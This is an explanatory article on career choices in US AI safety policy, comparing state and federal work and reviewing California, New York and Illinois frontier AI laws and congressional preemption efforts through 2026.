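# State or federal work as a career in US AI safety policy

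## The two routes and what career advisers say

AI safety policy is the use of law and public administration to reduce the risks of advanced AI, in particular the risk that AI systems cause a catastrophe or help people to cause one. Much of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few large developers build. In the United States, both the states and the federal government can make such policy. California and New York have enacted laws on frontier AI, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. People who want to work on AI safety policy in or close to government have to decide which level to aim for. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published a guide to that choice, *The US AI policy landscape*, in November 2025 and has since updated it.

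### What each level of government can do

A state legislature writes much of the law on how companies do business in the state. It can regulate products sold there, decide who is liable when a product does harm, and protect employees who report dangers at work. California's SB 53, for example, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks.

The governor signs or vetoes bills and directs the state's agencies, sometimes by executive order. The National Governors Association's *State Resource List on AI* (2024) includes two early orders. California's, from September 2023, led to a report on how the state could use generative AI and what harms might follow. Maryland's, from January 2024, dealt with AI in state government. Such orders direct agencies and put few duties on developers. Once a statute exists, agencies matter a good deal because they receive the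 reports and enforce the rules. Under SB 53, for example, developers report major incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

Congress makes law for the whole country, sets a federal budget of about $6 trillion a year, creates and abolishes agencies, and questions officials about how they carry out the law. But stand-alone bills rarely pass, as 80,000 Hours points out. Supporters of a proposal usually have to attach it to a bill that Congress must pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation, and opponents get many chances to weaken or remove it before the bill passes.

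Some levers exist only in Washington, most of them in the executive branch:

- Export controls on advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, decides which chips US companies may sell abroad and to whom.
- National security testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems and is developing ways to test for misuse and loss of control.
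- Treaties and other international agreements, which the president negotiates. Under the Constitution, states cannot make treaties.
- Military and intelligence uses of AI, including autonomous weapons.

80,000 Hours suggests starting from the risk a person most wants to reduce and working back to the policy tool. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse might choose liability rules, and someone worried about AI systems taking control might choose mandatory safety evaluations before release. States can legislate on both. For someone mainly worried about an AI race between the United States and China, the obvious tools are international agreements and chip controls, and state work offers little.

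Federal law can also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Even without a conflict, Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all if the subject falls within its constitutional powers, as interstate commerce and national defence do. Developers sell frontier models across state lines, so Congress could preempt a state law on them at any time. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate then removed.

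Most people who take either route become staff, who have influence because legislators vote on more subjects than anyone can master and rely on people they trust for the detail. In Congress, personal staff work for one member and handle both constituents' problems and a broad range of policy areas. Committee staff work on bills in their committee's field and do more of the drafting. State legislatures vary more, with members having their own staff in some and sharing staff with the leadership in others. Some also bring in outside experts, usually for a year. *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise* (Jones, 2025) describes fellowships that place scientists, doctors and engineers with legislators, committees and research offices in states including California, Idaho and West Virginia.

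### How the advice changed

The older advice focused on Washington. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) set senior posts in the federal government and Congress as the long-term goal and listed the committees and agencies most worth joining. It ranked a policy job at a leading AI company above a similarly senior one in Washington. The organisation's other guidance mentioned states only in passing, with California as the example.

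Nathan Calvin made a fuller argument for states in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and had helped shape SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the legislature had twelve days left to pass. Calvin said federal rules would be "much better" and that Congress could later replace California's law with a uniform standard. But Congress had talked for years about a data privacy law without passing one, and he did not expect it to act on AI soon. He had worked in the US Senate for a year, and by comparison he saw "a lot more opportunity to move policy" in the states.

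Calvin also argued that a state law can reach beyond the state. He held that California's leverage came more from the size of its market than from the AI companies' offices there. The bill covered any developer of a large enough model that did business in California, wherever its headquarters, and companies prefer to offer one product everywhere. This is usually called the California effect, in which companies follow a large state's rule nationwide, as they did with the vehicle emissions standards California adopted in the 1960s. Calvin cited Proposition 12 as legal support. This ballot measure sets housing conditions for pigs whose meat is sold in California, including pigs from other states. The pork industry sued, and the Supreme Court sided with California.

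Calvin acknowledged that the ruling was close and that a state may not use such rules to protect its own industry. He also acknowledged that a company might leave Montana sooner than California, and that whistleblower protections reach only employees who work in the state. A company weighs the revenue it earns in a state against the cost of complying. Calvin put the cost of complying with SB 1047 at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training a model, based on conversations with people who knew the measures involved. He also granted that companies had kept some products out of Europe because of regulation there. So the California effect is strongest for rules that cost little to follow in big markets. It is a weaker reason to spend a career on costly rules or in a small state.

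Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, but states kept passing laws on technology more broadly. In *Technology Federalism*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Kohler (2025) called them "regulators of first resort" on subjects where Congress had been slow. According to a Brookings (2025) podcast, states passed 238 technology laws in 2024, up 163% from the year before, on subjects ranging from political deepfakes to copyright. These laws are good evidence that states act quickly, but they only weakly suggest that states will act on catastrophic risk.

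By November 2025, 80,000 Hours listed state governments among the five kinds of institution it recommended, alongside the White House, federal departments and agencies, Congress, and think tanks and advocacy groups. It recommended major state governments "assuming state legislation remains feasible", and its best guess at the most promising states was California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. The first four are also the four most populous, which fits Calvin's point about markets. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*, keeps the same five states and adds that the field there is "less saturated". It warns that a federal law could override state work but still describes that work as worth considering.

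### The case for the states

Speed is the first reason advisers give for state work. In 2024 one party controlled the government in forty states, according to the Brookings podcast, and a bill in such a state faces fewer stages at which somebody can stop it. CSMaP's *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), from a research centre at New York University, predicted that the make-up of state governments would continue to help them legislate faster than Washington. But one-party control also reduces the number of promising states for any one job-seeker, because a staffer whose party is in a permanent minority will have little influence over what passes. CSMaP (2025) expects the divide between Republican and Democratic states on technology to deepen.

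State offices are small and have few technical people, so 80,000 Hours reasons that one capable hire can have an outsized influence. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, wrote that states were passing AI laws and then having to carry them out without the expertise that federal agencies usually have. It warned that even well-written laws might fail for that reason. If that is right, the neglected posts may be in the agencies that implement the laws as much as in the legislatures that write them.

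Advisers also say that state jobs are easier to get and bring responsibility sooner. This is probably true on average, but it depends on the federal job. Congress asks for few formal credentials, and 80,000 Hours says a strong performer there can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. The gap should be widest with the White House, where most posts go to people with years of experience or strong connections. Some state jobs with "AI" in the title do not concern frontier developers. Go Government's *Artificial Intelligence*, a general guide to public-service careers, describes state AI professionals as people who help agencies use the technology responsibly, which is useful work but a different career from AI safety policy.

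State laws can also influence other governments. 80,000 Hours cites Massachusetts on vaccination mandates, Florida on computer crime and Minnesota on data privacy as states whose laws set a pattern for others. These examples were chosen because they succeeded, and nobody has compared them with the state laws that other governments didn't copy. CSMaP sorts states by role: trailblazers lead with new rules, barometers wait for the federal government or the courts, and passengers follow other states. A job in a trailblazing state therefore has national reach only if other states follow its lead.

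### The case for Washington

80,000 Hours still says that federal policy "usually has a higher ceiling for impact". Federal jurisdiction covers all the leading American developers and key parts of the chip supply chain, and several of the strongest federal tools have no state equivalent. That power also makes mistakes more harmful. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in US government work than on most other governance paths, partly because a bad policy is hard to reverse.

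A federal statute also has an advantage over a state law in that no higher legislature can preempt it, but this advantage is limited because Congress seldom passes statutes. Much federal AI policy has come from the executive branch, where a new president can undo it. The Biden administration built broad controls on exports of advanced chips, and the Trump administration rolled them back in 2025. Calvin likewise thought President Biden's executive order on AI would be less durable than a law.

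Federal work builds more career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, knowledge and credentials that help a person get and do their next job. Experience in Congress helps people get jobs throughout the policy world. State work teaches transferable skills, but 80,000 Hours cautions that contacts and knowledge specific to one state may be of little use elsewhere. How much this matters depends on when a person expects the key decisions to be made. *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter from February 2026, advises beginners to get broad experience before specialising in AI. For people who expect the key decisions within three to five years, the 2025 guide recommends moving to AI work earlier and skipping long degrees. Its examples are congressional jobs and fellowships, but the reasoning favours any job a person can get soon, including one in state government.

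Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, leans further towards Washington. It has a guide to state-level work, and 80,000 Hours refers readers there for practical advice on the state route. The two advisers name much the same institutions but give them different amounts of attention. The 37-minute recorded introduction to policy careers in the institute's *Policy Career Guides* covers state governments for 42 seconds, Congress for more than two minutes and the executive branch for about three. The institute's *US Federal Agency Profiles* run to 27 episodes. The introduction dates from March 2025, before California or New York had enacted a frontier AI law, which may explain some of the difference.

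### What the advice rests on

This advice rests mostly on judgement. 80,000 Hours calls its choice of institutions "best guesses" and says that shifts in politics or AI development could change them. It describes the 2026 review as a "medium-depth investigation". Calvin's testimony is first-hand, but he was campaigning for a bill at the time.

In its older federal guide, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget by the number of senior executives and political appointees and got $142 million a year for each, a figure it called more of an upper bound. It supposed a typical entrant had about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, and it thought the median person in AI policy would have little social impact. Federal employees also told it about large savings and programmes they had brought about, but it said it had not been able to vet these stories. Its newer guides give no such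 estimate for a state legislative aide and do not compare the later careers of people who chose state work with those of people who chose federal work.

More than 90% of the Horizon Fellowship's "dozens of alumni" moved into full-time roles in policy and government, according to an advert for the 2026 fellowship that the jobs site PCDN reposted. The fellowship funds placements in government offices and policy organisations. The 90% figure doesn't measure what alumni achieved in those roles. The past placements that the advert names are all in federal offices and think tanks.

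## What work on state frontier AI bills has achieved

The advisers recommend state work partly because they think a few people can make a difference in a state capital. Frontier AI legislation is the obvious test of that claim. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on the largest developers. California's record is the most useful because we can compare successive drafts to see what changed and often infer who wanted the change.

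### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill and help its author draft and pass it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode.

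The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release, with outside auditors checking their work. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers. They would have sent their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

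The Senate passed an early version 32–1. In late August, after heavy industry lobbying, the final version still passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill targeted models by cost and scale, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. Yet he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Wiener replied that he would have welcomed this input while the bill could still be changed. If that is fair, the campaign got the bill through the legislature without finding out what the governor would sign.

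### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its members included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that third parties assess the models. These recommendations became the core of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, so the group probably influenced the bill's content as much as any campaigner did.

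The Senate had already passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May, when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the main duties on developers in July, to put the working group's recommendations into law. The May vote is therefore weak evidence of support for regulating developers.

Legislative committees also shaped the text. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a July hearing, sets out the committee's own amendments. They required developers to disclose when a model passed a capability threshold and to report imminent threats within 24 hours. They also added annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Committee staff write these analyses and often work out the amendments with the bill author's office.

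The audit requirement lasted less than two months. By September, according to a second analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill had changed in several ways to meet opponents' concerns:

- It no longer required audits.
- The revenue threshold for a "large" developer had risen from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum civil penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.
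- Contractors had lost their whistleblower protection.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* gives the final Senate vote as 29–8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Every developer the law covers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

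SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company can comply by following a weak framework. But the company must follow its framework, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Before SB 53, a company could drop a voluntary promise without explaining why.

### Encode's account

Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode at 15, described its work on both California bills in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026. When the interviewer asked whether she could have shaped SB 53 and New York's law more as a staffer for the legislators behind them, she said that California lets sponsors take part in negotiations and that Encode joined many of them, though Wiener made the decisions. She thinks outside groups rarely get such a role in other states.

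Much of the work was recruiting allies. For SB 1047, Encode brought in labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinated letters of support. Revanur argues that this helped SB 53 a year later, because legislators already knew the subject, the coalition already existed, and the governor had taken enough notice to set up his working group. Some people also worked on both bills. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was Encode's general counsel by the time of SB 53.

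In her most specific claim, Revanur says industry tried to remove coverage of companies' internal use of models from SB 53, and that it stayed in primarily because Encode negotiated hard. A company may use its most capable models internally for months before it releases them, if it releases them at all, and a law that covered only released models would not apply to that use.

The drafts fit Revanur's account of a fight over the internal-use clause, though they cannot show who saved it. The July version required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The September version still covered internal use, but instead of publishing the assessments, developers send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

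Revanur was describing her own organisation's success to an interviewer whose employer encourages people to take up this kind of work. But she agreed that new reasoning models had already made policymakers in Sacramento nervous, that Encode had to trade away the audits, and that many companies were publishing safety plans before any law required it. She also conceded that SB 1047 might have done some harm by proposing too much too soon.

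Revanur thinks the bigger gain is regulatory capacity, meaning that well-resourced states now have offices that could act quickly if Congress doesn't. It is too early to check this, because California's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027. She also says that states are short of expertise and of secure ways to handle the companies' information.

The work can also be unpleasant. During the final negotiations over SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's house at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI called the subpoena a routine part of litigation, but Revanur says Encode worried that its private conversations with legislators would leak.

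### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. In October, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, still listed it as awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature.

New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, which lets them change the bill without vetoing it. Hochul used this power to bring the RAISE Act close to SB 53. The version the legislature passed barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The agreement removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Bores and Gounardes kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents,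 much shorter than California's, and the law also created a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, the legislature made the agreed amendments in 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Revanur says Encode's job was easier in New York because California had gone first. That is plausible, but the precedent also helped the other side by giving Hochul a weaker text that she could press the sponsors to accept.

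### Illinois and third-party audits

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that California dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315, now Public Act 104-0538) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers need not publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. No company has yet had to undergo an audit under it.

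According to Digital Policy Alert, SB 315 began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory lending, and the Senate replaced its whole text before passing it on 21 May 2026. The House passed it within about a week. MeriTalk reports votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House.

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored the Illinois bill. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) lists Scott Wisor of Secure AI among the advocates who helped shape it. The Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53, so at least one small organisation worked on both laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

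Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor, which can see unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The main weakness, as Wisor points out, is that the auditor checks only whether a company is following its own framework. A company could pass and still release something dangerous. The Act also makes large developers pay the state's costs of administering it, which should help with the shortage of expertise if the agency spends the money on skilled staff.

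Apart from the audits, Illinois mostly adopted existing text. Its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar in scope and substance. Accounts differ on whether New York requires any audit. Dougherty reports that it requires one when a developer first becomes large enough, while Latham & Watkins find no equivalent of the Illinois audit rule in California or New York.

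All three laws ask for less than SB 1047 did. The table compares that bill with the laws in California and Illinois.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Before training begins | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, from 2028 |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
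| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |

Revanur responds that the standard can keep rising, and she cites the Illinois audits as evidence. They are fair evidence that the standard for audits can rise, but no state has brought back SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its ban on release, the parts of the bill that would have constrained developers most.

### Congress over the same period

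Members of Congress introduced about 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and 274 of them, fewer than 2%, became law. Over the same two years, Governor Newsom signed about 1,900 California bills. But he vetoed 189 in 2024, nearly one in six of those sent to him that year.

AI legislation follows the same pattern. States enacted more than a hundred AI measures in 2025. The best-known AI statute from Congress that year was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish someone's intimate images, including deepfakes, without their consent. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference, because many state measures are minor and Congress often puts AI provisions inside much larger bills. But states have enacted three laws on frontier developers, while Congress has enacted none.

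The Center for AI Policy did the same kind of advocacy in Washington. It wanted Congress to license the most advanced AI systems and also promoted smaller steps such as whistleblower protection. In two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and ran eight briefings. Its director estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

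The centre says congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, in one case expanding the powers of a safety office. Three offices quoted its endorsement in press releases. It does not claim to have got a frontier AI law passed, and a former employee said nobody really knows its overall impact. The centre closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. Former staff blame funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy, but also their own mistakes, above all hiring too quickly.

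Encode and its allies got a law passed within two years of introducing their first bill, a much better result for their effort than the centre's. But the centre was one troubled organisation, and it asked for far more than SB 53 contains. Groups like it also aim to build relationships that become useful later. Its record is better evidence that federal advocacy is slow than that it fails.

### How much credit a few people can take

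The state record supports the claim that small groups can matter. The same few organisations appear repeatedly, and SB 53 contains a clause that Encode fought for. But in each state they depended on a legislator willing to sponsor the bill and a governor willing to sign it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers had passed it, and Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten before she would sign it. The two governors and their advisers probably changed the substance of these bills more than anyone else. Those advisers are staff, so this is partly an argument for working in a governor's office.

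Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular person. Wiener might have found other sponsors, and the working group might have led to a similar bill without Encode. The laws are also becoming more similar. Once California had settled on a text, much of the drafting for other states was done, so someone joining the effort in a fourth state would probably add less unless they were pushing for something new, as the advocates in Illinois were.

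The evidence is weakest for legislative aides, the job most readers would take. Official analyses name bill authors and sponsoring organisations, and interviewers talk to founders and senators. The aides in Wiener's, Bores's and Edly-Allen's offices hardly appear, although they probably handled much of the drafting and negotiation. Their influence may well have been large, but the public record mainly shows the influence of outside advocates.

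## How to allow for federal override

Congress could displace all three state frontier laws with a single statute. Some of its members have wanted to override state AI laws since 2025, but none of their attempts had become law by early December 2026. Anyone considering a state job has to judge how likely an override is and how much of the work would survive one.

### From the moratorium to the lawsuits

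In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Senate Republicans turned it into a condition on federal broadband money, because the Senate's budget procedure allows only provisions that affect spending or revenue. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a milder five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas and then withdrew her support for it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it, since Cruz himself voted for removal once it was certain to lose.

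Republican leaders tried again late that year. They hoped to add preemption to the annual defence authorisation but gave up in early December.

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of contesting the states' AI laws in court. A state whose AI laws were "onerous" would also lose access to federal broadband money left over for purposes other than building networks.

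An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, and a state that can do without the money can keep its law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each federal move (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Butler is an advocate, but he is right about the limits of the order itself.

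In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It was a set of recommendations and did not change any law.

Colorado came under more direct pressure. Its 2024 AI Act covered discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier AI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

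The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, because Polis had signed the original Act with reservations and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025. Still, Colorado shows that a state law can lose much of its content without a court ruling or an act of Congress, especially if the state's own governor doubts it.

In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement. Under its theory, federal law preempts a statute like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law and does not bind courts, so courts would have to decide this question too.

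### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use and deploy the models.

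In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan wrote that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But the draft would have displaced California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of California's SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content. It offered only voluntary standards in place of the watermarking rules.

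The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual compliance audit and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. It also goes beyond the three state laws in two ways:

- The very largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, beyond the compliance check that Illinois requires. But the bill's test of adequacy is loose: the expected benefits of a model must outweigh its catastrophic risk.
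- The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary renewed it.

Section 9 of the bill, published by Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. A savings clause, which lists the state laws that a federal act leaves in force, preserves general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for children, and rules on states' own use of AI.

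The clause gives the least protection to the work that matters most to readers worried about catastrophe. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. Section 9 also has no expiry date, because the bill dropped the June draft's three-year limit in exchange for a narrower scope.

Some catastrophic-risk work would probably survive, because whistleblower protection and liability are not among the three subjects. On a literal reading, a state could even revive SB 1047's shutdown requirement, although a developer would surely argue that it conflicted with the federal emergency powers. The word "new" is also unclear, and a state might claim that duties already in force are exempt.

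In the Senate, Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a separate AI bill, according to a September Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the text at that point, so nobody outside the talks could tell how far the override would reach.

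On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan called for floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum that displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place. Advocacy groups had been pressing her on preemption since the summer. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts, and a coalition of local groups wrote to her on 17 June, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). That pressure may have influenced her, though the election had also strengthened her party's position.

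| Proposal | What states could no longer do | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Enforce most laws regulating AI, for ten years | Enforce general laws and laws that ease AI's adoption |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Regulate the development of models, for three years | Regulate use and deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Put new duties on developers in three subjects, with no end date | Regulate developers on other subjects, and regulate deployers |
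| Floor preemption (November 2026) | Keep rules weaker than the federal minimum | Keep or pass stricter rules |

### Is Congress still stalled?

In June 2026, an Associated Press story reported that Congress had stalled while states pressed ahead with narrower AI bills than before (Levy 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In the autumn, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

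Few of these proposals have moved far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9925 after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess. In September Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately, which suggests the leaders had not made AI a priority. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress.

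Congress is still stalled on passing laws, but members of both parties in both chambers have now negotiated over frontier AI in detail, and both sets of negotiators included preemption. Someone starting a state job in 2027 may hold it for several years, and it would be unwise to assume that Congress will do nothing in that time.

Democrats are due to hold majorities in both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard could follow. The change probably makes a broad moratorium much less likely. Its effect on the chance of some federal AI law is harder to predict, because many Democrats want one.

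Trump will still hold the veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A floor that leaves stricter state laws in place is hard to reconcile with the White House's request for a single light standard. If a law passes, it may well be a compromise that preempts state law on some subjects and preserves it on others, much as the FRONTIER Act does.

### One national standard or many

Supporters of a national standard argue that developers sell the same model everywhere and should not have to satisfy fifty sets of rules. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering clear and uniform standards instead of a patchwork. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also lists the need for uniformity among the reasons the sponsors gave for their June draft.

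This argument is weaker than it sounds for frontier AI, because the three state laws differ little and mostly affect a few rich companies. Differing state rules are a bigger problem for small firms, which AB 2013 covers along with large ones.

A better argument is that the federal government can do things that states cannot. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from $15 million, and let it offer technical experts salaries above the usual federal scale. No state office has comparable access to classified intelligence about weapons, which matters for judging whether a model could help someone build one. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules by opting in to receive reports and seeking penalties of up to $1 million a day.

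The main objection is that Congress rarely acts, so a weak national law could stay weak for years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft turned the current floor "into a federal ceiling". He sees state lawmakers as a backstop when Congress fails to act. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* similarly argues that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI accepted the idea of a national standard but said it should protect at least as much as it preempts.

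Steinhauser's test seems fair, and the FRONTIER Act comes closer to meeting it than the draft did. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, called the Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date and welcomed its narrower preemption, in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. Purser still wanted changes to the text.

Floor preemption would answer Carson's objection, but it would not give companies the uniformity they want. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is easy to compare with a longer federal one. A state law with stricter audits but a narrower definition of catastrophic risk would be much harder to classify, and settling the question might take years of litigation.

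### Did state bills provoke preemption?

State work could do harm if state laws mainly cause Congress to ban such laws. There is some evidence that they do. Supporters of the moratorium complained of about a thousand state AI bills, and Trump's order criticised Colorado's law specifically. But the House passed the moratorium in May 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier law. SB 1047 may have alarmed the industry, yet most of the thousand bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Someone working on a frontier bill therefore bears only a small part of the responsibility for that first attempt at a ban.

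The evidence that Congress used state laws as a template is more direct. Trahan's office said the June draft would "elevate" leading state laws to national standards. The FRONTIER Act has the same computing threshold as SB 53, and the same casualty and damage thresholds in its definition of catastrophic risk. It also requires published frameworks, as all three states do, and annual compliance audits, as Illinois does.

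Both claims can be true of the same bill. Companies facing several state laws have a reason to want a federal one, and members of Congress who like the state laws can ask for the same provisions in return. On balance, the template claim is better supported for frontier AI. But a deal could also override state laws that nobody copies, as the June draft would have done with AB 2013, and that loss should be counted too.

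### What an override would leave of the work

The worst case is a federal law that overrides a state law without replacing it, before the state law has had any effect. If Congress barred third-party audits in 2027, before Illinois requires its first, the people who won the Illinois audit clause would have gained only what they had learned.

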